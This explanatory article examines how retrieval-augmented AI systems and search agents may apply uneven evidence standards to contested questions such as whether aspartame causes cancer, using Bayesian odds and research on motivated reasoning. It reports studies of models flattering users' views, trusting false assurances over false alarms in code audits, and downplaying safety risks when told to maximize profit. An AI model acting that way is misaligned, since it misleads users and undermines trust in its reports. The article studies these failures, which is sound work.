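# Asymmetric evidence standards in retrieval-augmented answers to contested questions

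## How a search-connected AI system answers a contested question

A retrieval-augmented AI system fetches documents and uses them to write an answer, usually with citations. The answer is written by a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text in reply to a request. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Google Search with AI Overviews and Microsoft's Bing Chat among the products with retrieval built in. When a model relies on its training alone, its knowledge goes out of date and it sometimes makes up facts. Retrieval helps with both problems.

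Retrieval also requires the system to decide which documents to open, which to believe and what to do when they disagree. The person reading the search results used to make these decisions. A system applies an asymmetric evidence standard if it demands more of a document that supports one conclusion than of an equally good document that supports the other, or if it believes a document more readily when the user likes the conclusion.

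### The aspartame question

"Is aspartame linked to cancer?" is a good question for tracing how a search-connected AI system produces an answer. Aspartame is an artificial sweetener used in diet drinks, chewing gum and yogurt since the 1980s. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) uses the question as the lead example from a collection built to test which claims models treat as true. Each question in the collection has real web pages on both sides.

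IARC and JECFA published their verdicts on aspartame together in *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023). IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", citing limited evidence on liver cancer. JECFA, an expert committee on food additives that WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, found the evidence of an association in humans "not convincing" and left the acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. A 70 kg adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed that limit. The verdicts differ less than they seem to, because IARC assesses hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while JECFA assesses risk, which is how likely harm is at a given exposure.

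The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disagreed with IARC, saying that the new label "does not mean that aspartame is actually linked to cancer" (Michigan Public, 2023).

The underlying studies also reach different conclusions. Debras, Chazelas and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial sweeteners and cancer risk*, followed 102,865 French adults for a median of 7.8 years. Higher consumers of aspartame developed cancer at a rate about 15% above that of non-consumers (95% confidence interval 3% to 28%). Boon, Marchitti and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Nonsugar Sweeteners and Cancer Epidemiology Studies*, reviewed 90 studies and found no consistent association between any sweetener and any cancer. The pooled analysis in *The association of artificial sweeteners intake and risk of cancer* found a relative risk of 0.99 for artificial sweeteners as a group, where 1 means no difference,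 and includes a warning against applying that figure to individual compounds.

### What makes a question contested

A question is contested if informed people or credible sources give opposing answers to it. A document's or answer's stance is the side it supports. Wan and colleagues used a looser working test, counting a question as contested if websites supported both answers. This makes it easier to build a dataset, but it includes questions where one side has websites but little other support. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of commercial systems, used 168 debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan site that sets out arguments on disputed issues.

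Documents can also conflict when there is no real dispute. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two pages may give different birth years for Michael Jordan because one is about the basketball player and the other is about a professor of the same name. A good answer then gives both years and explains that they belong to different people. If instead one page has the year wrong, the system should discard it. Neither treatment works for aspartame, because the pages are about the same substance and serious people defend both readings.

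Some contested questions are disputes of fact. Better measurements could in principle settle "Do compression garments improve athletic performance?", a question from the collection by Wan and colleagues. "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?", from the same collection, is mostly a dispute of value, which no trial will settle. Many questions mix the two. "Are electric cars really green?" depends on a car's lifetime emissions and on what a person is willing to call green. The aspartame question is mainly factual, but it involves a value judgement once the answer addresses whether limited evidence is enough to warn people off diet drinks. The quality of a document means something different for each kind of dispute. A larger and better controlled study deserves more weight on a point of fact. Documents can't be ranked this way on a point of value, where unfairness is more likely to appear as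 a missing argument or a dismissive paraphrase.

### Fixed pipelines and search agents

In the simplest retrieval-augmented systems, software turns the user's question into a query, a retriever (the search component) ranks documents by how well they match it, the top few go into the model's input, and the model writes an answer. These steps run once, in a fixed order, whatever the documents contain.

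A search agent writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and decides when to stop. An early example was WebGPT, an OpenAI system that Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained to use a text-only browser. It could run a search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or quote a passage, and the quoted passages became the references for its answer. It could also end the session without answering by labelling the question nonsensical or controversial.

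Current agents keep the same basic loop. In the set-up of Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, the model at step *t* receives a history

*h*ₜ = (*q*, τ₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, τₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

where *q* is the question, each τ is a stretch of the model's written reasoning, each *a* is an action such as a search, and each *o* is what came back. From this the model produces its next piece of reasoning and its next action, until it answers or hits a limit. The history is the important part for present purposes. Whatever the agent reads early on, and whatever it wrote about it, feeds into every later choice, so a small lean at the start can grow.

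Deep research agents are search agents that produce long reports with citations. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides their work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report.

### Six points where the standard can become uneven

The six points are wording the query, ranking the results, choosing which pages to open, judging each page, deciding when to stop, and writing the answer with citations. In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides in advance which pages to open and when to stop, so the system takes a set number of top results regardless of what they conclude. A search agent makes both choices as it goes and can take into account the pages it has already read.

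**Query wording.** A user may ask whether aspartame is linked to cancer, whether it is safe, or why it causes cancer. The last question assumes an answer, as real questions often do. One of the debate questions in *DeepTRACE* is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The system then rewords the question for the search engine. Wan and colleagues searched both for statements that aspartame is safe and for statements that it is harmful, because they wanted pages from each side. A commercial system may search for only one side, but it can still find opposing pages, since Wan and colleagues note that a search for "aspartame is safe" also brings up pages arguing the opposite.

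An agent also writes follow-up queries, and *SmartSearch* (2026) warns that poor ones can derail a search. An agent scrutinizes documents unequally if, for example, it searches for criticism of the IARC classification after reading about it, but searches no further after reading the review by Boon and colleagues.

**Ranking.** Retrievers mostly score how well a text matches the query, not how good the text is. To pick passages out of web pages, Wan and colleagues had a small model convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then multiplied the lists together to get a similarity score. A news story with "aspartame" and "cancer" in the headline may score higher on such a measure than a review of "nonsugar sweeteners" that covers the same ground. If pages on one side of a dispute tend to use the words that users type, they rank higher without any involvement from the language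 model that writes the answer.

**Choice of pages to open.** An agent usually sees a list of search results first. The search tool in *DeepPlanner* (2025) returns ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. Liu and Zhu gave their agents five results at a time, with snippets of up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a separate tool for fetching the full document. A title or snippet can reveal a page's conclusion before the agent has seen any of its methods. The agent can therefore skip a page because of its stance, and the finished answer won't show that it did.

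**Judgement of a page.** Both of the main aspartame documents warrant caution. Debras and colleagues acknowledge possible selection bias, possible residual confounding (heavy consumers may differ from other people in ways the analysis didn't fully account for) and possible reverse causality (people may change their diet because they are already becoming ill). The American Beverage Association, the trade body for soft drinks makers, paid for the review by Boon and colleagues, who all work for the association or for one of two consulting firms. A system that mentions only the funding or only the confounding is applying different standards to the two documents.

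Some objections need checking before a system gives them any weight. Boon and colleagues object that one of the liver cancer studies behind the IARC decision measured sweetener consumption between 1972 and 1982, before US regulators had approved aspartame for drinks. According to the US National Cancer Institute's *Artificial Sweeteners and Cancer*, the drinks in those studies mainly contained aspartame in the periods concerned. These statements are unlikely both to be right about the same study. An even-handed system would check which is right, or at least report the disagreement, whichever side that helped.

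The model may lack the information it needs to make these judgements. In *DeepPlanner*, a separate browsing agent reads the page and returns only the content relevant to the query, so it could easily omit a funding statement at the bottom. Wan and colleagues deliberately gave their models only paragraphs of text, without the web address or publication date.

**Stopping.** Every agent needs a rule for when to stop searching, and designers choose quite different ones. Liu and Zhu cut theirs off at 128 turns or 150 minutes. In *DAGent* (2026), the written instructions require the agent to stop and review its research before writing, provide for a mandatory return to the search phase, and forbid it to give up. Such a rule makes sense when there is one correct answer to find. A contested question has no point at which the answer has clearly been found, so the agent has a lot of freedom over when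 to stop. It might stop after two reassuring pages on aspartame but keep searching after two alarming ones, which would hold the alarming conclusion to a higher standard of evidence.

**Writing with citations.** Finally, the model writes an answer and links its statements to their sources. It must still choose which findings to include, their order, and how favorably to describe them. For example, it could introduce the French results with either "a large study found" or "one observational study suggested".

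### The model's prior and the user's wishes

Training leaves a language model with a prior, an answer that it leans towards before it reads any documents. The prior can still influence the answer after retrieval. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues point out that it is hard to make sure an answer rests only on the documents, because the model's knowledge is stored in the same weights that do the reading and writing. The prior can even determine whether a search takes place. An agent in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) has instructions to search the web if it considers that it lacks some knowledge. A model with such instructions may be less likely to search for evidence on aspartame if its prior is that the scare was overblown.

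The user's wishes can also influence the answer. Someone who writes "I've been drinking diet cola for twenty years, that's fine, isn't it?" clearly wants to hear that it is. A model's tendency to side with the user more than the evidence warrants is called sycophancy.

One likely source of this asymmetry is training on human approval. Nakano and colleagues collected around 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two answers to the same question, and trained a reward model to predict those choices. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted approval. They told raters to look for relevant, coherent answers with trustworthy references, which should help. But if raters still slightly favor answers they already agree with, the reward model will learn to score those answers higher.

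A model's prior and its tendency to please the user can favour different conclusions. For example, a model that leans towards "no link" may get a question from a user who is convinced that diet cola made a relative ill. If the answer is lopsided, a reader cannot tell from the answer alone which of the two caused it.

### Why accurate citations do not settle the matter

Citations let a reader check whether a source supports the sentence attached to it, but they are much less help in judging whether the system chose its sources fairly. The two short answers about aspartame below would both pass a citation check.

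| Answer | Sentence | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning yes | The WHO's cancer agency classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic to humans in 2023. | IARC and JECFA |
| Leaning yes | In a French study of 102,865 adults, higher consumers of aspartame developed cancer at a rate about 15% above that of non-consumers. | Debras and colleagues |
| Leaning yes | Two of the three studies behind the 2023 classification found an association with liver cancer, one of them among people with diabetes. | National Cancer Institute |
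| Leaning no | A review of 90 studies found no consistent association between any sweetener and any cancer. | Boon and colleagues |
| Leaning no | A pooled analysis put the relative risk of cancer for artificial sweeteners as a group at 0.99. | *The association of artificial sweeteners intake and risk of cancer* |
| Leaning no | In a large US study, people who drank more aspartame-containing beverages had no higher risk of lymphoma, leukemia or brain cancer. | National Cancer Institute |

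Someone who reads only the first answer won't learn that the reviews exist, or that JECFA reached its own verdict, which appears in the press release the answer cites. The second answer leaves out the IARC classification, the French study and who paid for the review of 90 studies. Both answers cite the National Cancer Institute's fact sheet, which covers both sides, so even a balanced source can be used to support a one-sided answer.

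Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measure the two properties separately. Citation accuracy is the number of citations whose source supports the sentence, divided by the number of citations in the answer. Both answers above score 3 out of 3. Their one-sidedness measure is 1 if an answer to a debate question lacks either points for or points against, and 0 if it includes both, so each answer scores 1. This measure is crude, because adding "some experts disagree" to either answer could lower its score to 0 and leave the reader hardly better informed.

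Both measures also use only the finished answer and its listed sources. They exclude pages that the agent found but never opened, and pages that it opened and rejected for a flaw it had accepted in other sources. A one-sided answer does not prove that the agent applied an uneven standard, because on some questions nearly all of the good evidence is on one side.

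## What an unequal evidence standard is

Probability theory provides a way to measure how much each document counted and how much it should have counted. Both measurements are needed to distinguish lopsided evidence from a lopsided reading of it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule describes how a new piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

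posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before reading the document at hand, and the posterior odds are the odds after reading it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

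*The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which Daphne puts the odds that humans are the main cause of climate change at 0.5 to 1, or 33%. She then reads a study that is three times as consistent with that claim as with its denial, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds triple to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and she changes her mind. A reader with several independent documents multiplies the odds by each document's likelihood ratio in turn. Two papers about the same patients are not fully independent, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

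Bayes' rule specifies how to use a likelihood ratio, but not how to determine one. Kahan illustrates this with a man who is convinced that humans are not changing the climate. The US National Academy of Sciences disagrees, so he infers that its members have no expertise on the subject and gives their report no weight. He applies the rule correctly, but he chose the likelihood ratio based on the report's conclusion, and checking his arithmetic would not reveal that.

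### Two ways for the weight to be unequal

An evidence standard is the rule, written down or not, by which a system turns a document into a likelihood ratio. It can be expressed as a function

*w*(*q*, *d*, *u*, *s*)

where *w* is the factor by which the document multiplies the odds of the conclusion it supports. The quality of the document is *q*, its direction (the conclusion it supports) is *d*, the conclusion that the user prefers is *u*, and the name of the source is *s*. If *w* is 3, a study that finds a cancer link triples the odds of a link, and a study that finds none triples the odds of no link. A page that the system never opens has a *w* of 1, so the function covers the choice of pages as well as the judgement of them.

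A system has a **conclusion-dependent asymmetry** if *w* changes when only the document's direction changes:

*w*(*q*, yes, *u*, *s*) ≠ *w*(*q*, no, *u*, *s*)

It has a **user-dependent asymmetry** if *w* changes when only the user's preference changes:

*w*(*q*, *d*, yes, *s*) ≠ *w*(*q*, *d*, no, *s*)

Symmetric scepticism means that *w* stays constant under both changes. It should still vary with quality.

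These definitions only work if the quality of evidence is judged separately from whether its conclusion is right. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, suggest four criteria for science questions: how credible the source is, how specific the text is, how recent the findings are, and whether they come from controlled experiments or from a witness. They wrote stronger and weaker versions of evidence for the same correct answer and showed them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Both models stated higher confidence with the stronger versions, but their answers did not always become more accurate.

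The source's name is a separate input to the function because its effect can hide the others. A name is informative about reliability, so a weight that changes with it is not necessarily wrong. But if most industry-funded reports on a question reach the same conclusion, distrust of industry will look like distrust of that conclusion. Only a comparison that keeps the name constant can separate the two kinds of distrust.

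Unequal treatment of one pair of documents proves little, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. In *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, a review of research on human judgement, Hahn and Harris (2014) consider a bias interesting only if the deviation persists on average across a broad range of cases and reduces accuracy. Unequal weight can also be justified. For example, a small trial can be stronger evidence when it finds an effect than when it finds none.

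### Six studies and a discount

Suppose a system reads six independent, equally good studies of aspartame and cancer. Three find a link and three find none, and each deserves a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of its conclusion. If the system starts at even odds, the first three studies multiply the odds of a link by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the other three divide them by 27. The system ends where it began, at 50%.

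Now suppose it gives each "no link" study a weight of only 1.5. Together, the three studies divide the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 instead of 27. The odds of a link become 27/3.375, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of about 89%.

The system can do this without making a false statement. For example, it might note that the three "no link" studies relied on people's memory of what they drank, but leave out that the three "link" studies did too.

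| System | Weight of each "link" study | Weight of each "no link" study | Odds of a link | Probability of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 3 | 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Conclusion-dependent | 3 | 1.5 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| User-dependent, user expects a link | 3 | 1.5 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| User-dependent, user expects no link | 1.5 | 3 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Never opens "no link" pages | 3 | 1 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
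| Harsh to everything | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Believes everything too easily | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

More reading makes the error worse. Halving the weight of one side's studies doubles the odds with every pair of studies, so ten pairs would give odds of 1,024 to 1. Even a mild discount, from 3 to 2.5, would give about 6 to 1, or 86%, after ten pairs. The odds would grow more slowly with real documents because they overlap. But a deep research agent may read dozens of pages, so a bias too small to notice on any one page could still decide the answer.

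If the user-dependent system's users are evenly divided, its errors cancel out across them. An auditor who averaged over all users would therefore find the system balanced, even though it misleads every one of them.

### "Can I believe this?" and "must I believe this?"

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described in 1991 how people come to apply such discounts. As Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) summarize the idea in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, people in effect ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they want to be true and "Must I believe this?" about claims they want to be false.

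Both questions tend to produce the answer the person wants. Someone who asks "can I believe this?" can usually stop at the first decent evidence and say yes, because almost any claim has some evidence in its favor. If the question is "must I believe this?", a person who keeps looking will usually find a reason to say no, because almost any evidence has some weakness in its method, analysis or sample.

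The harsher question often leads to better reasoning. Dawson and colleagues asked 44 Cornell students to test the hypothesis that everyone in a sample with a particular emotional temperament had died early. The students saw four cards, each representing a person, and chose two to turn over. The correct choice includes the card for someone who died late, because that person might have the temperament and so refute the hypothesis. Most people overlook this card. When the hypothesis implied an early death for people of the student's own temperament, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% when it concerned the other temperament. The students could evidently reason well, but they mostly did so when they had a reason to want the hypothesis to be wrong.

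A search agent asking "can I believe this?" might quote a favorable abstract and move on. If it asks "must I believe this?", it might read the methods, look up who funded the work and search for published criticism. The second routine is better research, but an agent that applies it only to evidence for one conclusion will find more flaws on that side even if both sides have equally many.

### Isolated demands for rigor

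The blogger Scott Alexander describes the same fault in Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). He imagines a "Science Czar" who judges research on the minimum wage. One team finds a benefit at *p* < 0.05, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no effect. The Czar asks for *p* < 0.01. When the team meets that standard, the Czar objects that the study is only correlational. When the team runs a randomized trial, the Czar worries that other teams may have left disappointing trials unpublished. Alexander considers all these demands reasonable. Then another team studies six restaurants in Ohio and reports a statistically nonsignificant trend in the opposite direction, and the Czar declares the debate over.

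Each of the Czar's objections is sound, so nobody could detect the bias by examining them one at a time. The evidence of bias is that the Czar accepted the restaurant study. Similarly, a reader can judge whether an AI system's criticism of a document is fair only by seeing what the system accepted from the other side.

The Czar's case is also unusually easy to prove. Six restaurants are plainly weaker evidence than a randomized trial, so the Czar gave a worse document more weight than a better one. If the two documents were about equally good, an accuser would first have to show that they were.

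Alexander's test is whether a person would apply the same argument to everything else. He says he could have assessed a probabilistic argument for the Gospels by checking whether it worked equally well for Mormonism.

### What does not count as an unequal standard

People can hold different opinions while applying the same evidence standard. In Kahan's example, Rita starts with odds of 0.01 to 1 that humans are the main cause of climate change. She gives the study the same likelihood ratio of 3 as Daphne does, and her probability rises from 1% to 3%. Daphne now accepts the claim and Rita still rejects it, although they treated the evidence identically. Ron and Rose do not change their estimates because they had already read the study and taken it into account. A language model may likewise not update on a famous study if it saw the study in training, and counting it again at full weight would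 be a mistake.

An opinion creates asymmetry when it determines how much weight a document gets, as with the man who dismissed the National Academy. There is a dispute over how much of this asymmetry is unreasonable. Hahn and Harris argue that a surprising report can justify trusting its source less.

A one-sided answer can be fair if the good evidence is on one side, and an answer that covers both sides can still be unfair. For example, the system that reached 8 to 1 could describe all six studies, give arguments for and against, and pass the one-sidedness test that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used, but its caveats would still be asymmetric.

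**Uniform harshness or credulity.** Alexander does not object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's doubts about the statistics behind IQ, because Shalizi is just as demanding about everything else. In the table, the harsh system and the credulous one both end at 50%.

Uniform harshness can still help one side, because it keeps the model closer to its starting estimate. Suppose a model starts at 20% for a link, then is given four good studies that find one and one that does not. With a weight of 3 for each study, it ends at 87%. With a weight of 1.5, it ends at 46% and still rates a link as unlikely. The lower weight is a fault, but it applies equally to studies on both sides.

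Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, distinguish a general change in strictness from a one-sided one. They asked AI models to check code for security holes using notes from an analysis tool, some of them fabricated. A false assurance stated that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm stated that an existing check was missing. For comparison, the models also received true notes about the same operations. False assurances moved verdicts further towards what they claimed than false alarms did, by an average of 0.16 across seven models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). If the notes had only made the models more or less willing to flag code, both kinds of false note would have shifted verdicts by similar amounts. The models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. The standard they applied to a note thus depended on its conclusion, even though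 no user had stated a preferred verdict. However, auditing code is a different task from answering a contested question.

A model can have a good reason to move towards a user's opinion, because that opinion can itself be evidence, particularly if the user knows the subject. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate this from sycophancy. They ask models for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user, and they measure the change in log odds. GPT-4o mini moved 0.40 towards the user's view, but it moved 0.32 when the opinion was a third person's. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, moved 1.16, and essentially all of that depended on the opinion being the user's. The separation is imperfect, since Atwell and colleagues suspect that mentioning only one outside opinion may hint at what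 the user thinks.

User-dependent asymmetry is narrower than sycophancy. A toxicologist's opinion that aspartame is safe is evidence with its own likelihood ratio, so it gives the system a reason to raise the odds of "safe" somewhat, but not to start finding fault with the French study. If the toxicologist points out a real error in that study, however, the system should give the study less weight, whichever conclusion the toxicologist prefers.

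### Why "motivated" is a claim about causes

*Motivated Skepticism*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong by Vladimir_Nesov, PeerInfinity and Grognor, defines the term as applying more skepticism to claims that one dislikes, or intuitively disbelieves, than to claims that one likes. Disliking a claim and disbelieving it can produce the same behavior, but they are different causes, and Kahan criticizes researchers for confusing them. In confirmation bias, people weigh new evidence according to what they already believe, whereas in motivated reasoning they weigh it according to a goal other than accuracy, such as staying in good standing with their political group. That goal may also have produced their existing beliefs, in which case the weight they give to evidence will match those beliefs under either explanation.

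An experiment can separate the effect of a person's goal from that of their prior beliefs by changing only the goal. Kahan describes a study in which some people with strong pro-market views read about geoengineering, a technical response to climate change that might avoid restrictions on business. They then rated the evidence for global warming as stronger. Prior belief alone would not predict this, because the material changed what accepting the evidence would mean for them.

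People can also show such patterns without any apparent stake in the answer. In experiments from the 1960s, participants drew colored chips from a bag and judged which color was in the majority. After runs of conflicting evidence that should have cancelled out, their judgments did not always return to the starting point. Hahn and Harris doubt that anyone could care much about the color of the chips, so they count the result as evidence against explanations based on motives.

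A language model's goal is easier to change, because it can be a sentence in the instructions. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models on documents from a fictional manufacturer. Each document contained an ambiguous warning sign, such as a rising number of safety incidents, and a reassurance from an in-house expert. In some trials the instructions also told the model to maximize profitability, which raised the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points over 3,600 trials. A new objective might reasonably change what a company does about a risk, but the models also rated the same risk as less severe. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to pursue safety had almost no effect (0.6 points).

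So calls this motivated reasoning. The experiment shows that the instruction caused the change, but the follow-up gives some reason to doubt that a profit motive explains it. Telling the models to pursue profit and safety together raised dismissals by 6.4 points, and asking for "reasonable diligence" raised them by 6.1, both just short of statistical significance. The effect may come from business language in general. The models' written reasoning looks like rationalization, since it acknowledged the risk in over 99% of cases and more often cited money as grounds for dismissing it when the instruction was to maximize profit. But this reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, as So acknowledges, and the main results do not depend on it.

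The code audits show how an asymmetry might arise without a motive. A model can refute a false alarm just by finding the safety check in the code, but to refute a false assurance it has to notice that something is missing, which may be harder.

For these reasons, the two definitions of asymmetry refer only to behavior. Atwell and colleagues similarly treat a model's stated probabilities as commitments made in its output, without assuming that they match anything inside the model. The cause still matters for fixing the problem. If a model discounts "no link" studies because of its own prior, it should keep discounting them when a user who hopes for "no link" takes over the conversation. If it discounts them because it favors the answer the user hopes for, it should switch to discounting the other side's studies, and correcting its prior about aspartame would do little to stop this.

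## When stricter scrutiny of one side is justified

Some unequal scrutiny is reasonable. A surprising report can cast doubt on its source, nobody has time to check everything equally closely, some mistakes do more harm than others, and giving both sides equal space can misrepresent the evidence. But a reason to doubt a source or read a study more closely is not automatically a reason to give it less weight.

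### Surprising reports

Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a claim, H, and does not know how good a particular source is. The source is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). Because H is probably true and good sources mostly report the truth, a good source would probably report H. A source that reports not-H is therefore more likely to be useless, which gives the reader a reason to distrust it.

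A good source would report H with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a useless one with probability 0.5. After a report of H, the chance that the source is good rises from 50% to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.5), or 62%. After a report of not-H, it falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.5), or 26%. This holds even if the reader has no preference about H. Hahn and Harris's argument that surprise can justify distrust rests on cases like this.

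The reader must also decide how far to lower their belief in H. A report of not-H has a probability of 0.7 if H is false (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) and 0.3 if H is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 7/3 (about 2.3), which lowers belief in H from 90% to 79%. This calculation already allows for the chance that the source is useless.

It is a mistake to lower the source's rating to 26% first and then use that rating to decide how much its report counts. This counts the prior twice, once when the reader uses the report to rate the source and again when the reader uses that rating to weigh the report. A source with a 26% chance of being good is right about 61% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and leaves belief in H at 85%. Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake pre-screening. They argue that it explains why people who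 disagree about economics, climate change or medicine often also disagree about which experts are credible.

| Reports received by a reader who starts at 90% | Correct belief in H | Belief after double-counting |
|---|---|---|
| Not-H | 79% | 85% |
| H | 95% | 96% |
| H, then not-H from a second source | 90% | 95% |
| Not-H, then H from a second source | 90% | 94% |

The harm is clearest in the last two rows, where two conflicting reports from equally trusted sources should cancel out, but the reader who double-counts becomes more confident. Someone who started at 10% would move just as far in the opposite direction.

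Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, derive the general result in a similar model, where a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The reader's prior for the hypothesis affects how much their trust in the source changes, but not the likelihood ratio of that one report.

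Prior differences in trust do affect how much weight people give evidence. In one example, Alice starts at 75% for a hypothesis and Bob at 25%. Alice gives the first source a 60% chance of being reliable and the second 40%, and Bob does the reverse. The first source then supports the hypothesis and the second opposes it. Alice rises to 87% and Bob falls to 20%, although both have followed Bayes' rule. If they swap starting opinions but keep their views of the sources, they move closer together instead. So a system that rates one journal as more reliable than another can end up favoring a conclusion without any bias towards it, provided that it had grounds for that rating before it processed the journals' findings.

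In the model, one source's reports can also deserve different weights depending on their direction. Suppose a news site has an even chance of being reliable, and that if it is unreliable it runs an alarming story 80% of the time whatever the truth. An alarming story from it deserves a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and a reassuring one deserves 6. Likewise, a finding of harm deserves extra weight when it comes from a trade body that would usually publish reassurance. Weighting reports differently by their conclusions is justified in these cases, but it requires separate evidence of how the source tends to report, and disagreement with the system's prior is not enough.

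A source's lower rating can properly carry over to other subjects. After its surprising report, the source in the first example deserves a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 on an unrelated question, down from 2.3. But the lower rating may mislead if the opinion that made the report surprising was wrong. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang model people who learn how accurate sources are by comparing the sources' reports with their own reasoning, and find that small biases in that reasoning can produce large ideological differences in trust. In the experiment reported in *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), people who received outside feedback learned to trust credible sources whatever their party.

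#### Telling a user that a study is "weak"

An AI system might call a study "weak" because the study had no control group, or because its result seems unlikely given everything else the system has learned. Users will probably take the word as a comment on the method, so if the system used it because the result seemed unlikely, they will mistake the system's prior for an assessment of the study's quality.

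A user with no opinion on H who reads about the not-H report above should lower their belief in H from 50% to 30%. If they adopt the system's lowered rating of the source, they lower it only to 39%. A user who already shares the system's 90% belief in H ends up at 85% instead of 79%, because that belief is counted twice, once in the system's rating of the source and once in the user's own starting belief.

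The system's prior may still be useful, especially if it rests on many good studies. The system should then state it separately, for example as "most earlier studies found no link", so that the user can check it. If the system calls a study "weak", it should name the specific flaw and look for the same flaw in studies that reach the opposite conclusion.

### Searching harder for flaws

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that it can be reasonable to search harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence. He first rejects the cruder position that one can simply ignore such evidence, which he takes from a puzzle by Saul Kripke. Someone who believes that capital punishment deters murder can infer that any evidence against this is misleading, and since it seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence, it seems sensible to ignore all contrary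 evidence. The standard solution, from Gilbert Harman, is that the new evidence may remove the justification for the original belief, and therefore for calling the evidence misleading.

Kelly also objects that dogmatism makes a person's beliefs depend on the order in which they receive evidence. When two equally reliable authorities disagree, a dogmatist sides with whichever one they happened to consult first, perhaps because that person's office was closer. Kelly assumes that this order should make no difference to what a person can reasonably believe. He uses the same principle against psychologists who allow people to give less weight to studies that contradict a well-supported belief.

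Double-counting also fails this test. If a reader starts at 50% and reads two sources like those in the first example, one reporting H and one reporting not-H, they should end at 50% in either order. A reader who double-counts ends at 54% if the report of H came first and 46% if it came second. If a search agent made this mistake, the ranking of its search results would bias its conclusion even if it read every page.

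Kelly defends examining an argument more closely when one disbelieves its conclusion, rather than dismissing it. He imagines Cebes, a companion of Socrates who does not believe in immortal souls, hearing an argument that human beings have them. In one version, Cebes concludes that the argument must be flawed because its conclusion is false. In the other, he suspects a flaw, examines the argument unusually closely and finds that a word changes its meaning halfway through. He would have missed this if he had liked the conclusion. But he rejects the argument because of the flaw, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in immortal souls had found it.

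The same applies to explanations. If a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour, a person who doubts deterrence is more likely to look for another cause. If they find a plausible one, the figures support deterrence less strongly for them than for someone who hasn't thought of that cause. Kelly's premise is that support for a hypothesis depends partly on which rival explanations a person knows about.

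The remaining premise is that how long to examine something is a practical question. It can depend on whether a person has a flight to catch, whereas how confident they should be depends on their evidence. Scientists spend more effort on results their theories cannot explain than on results their theories can explain, and Kelly does not think this is unreasonable. He argues that it is at least unclear why the same habit should be unreasonable in an individual.

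This habit also makes people's final beliefs depend on the order in which they see the evidence, since an early opinion determines which studies they examine closely. Kelly replies that two people with the same data may still know of different flaws and rival explanations. In that broader sense they have different evidence, so they can reasonably reach different conclusions.

He does concede that people who know about this habit should be less confident in the beliefs it favors, because they know which way it has skewed their evidence. Suppose a search agent examines three "no link" studies closely and finds serious flaws in two, then skims three "link" studies of the same type and finds none. Until it examines the "link" studies as closely, it should assume that about two of them have serious flaws as well.

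*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) accepts part of Kelly's case but requires that the scrutiny could have changed the person's mind. Someone who will reject every opposing study, however careful the review looks, can predict the verdict from the study's conclusion alone, just as the dogmatist can. This suggests testing a search agent by checking whether it ever concludes, after a close reading, that a study is sound and counts against its earlier answer.

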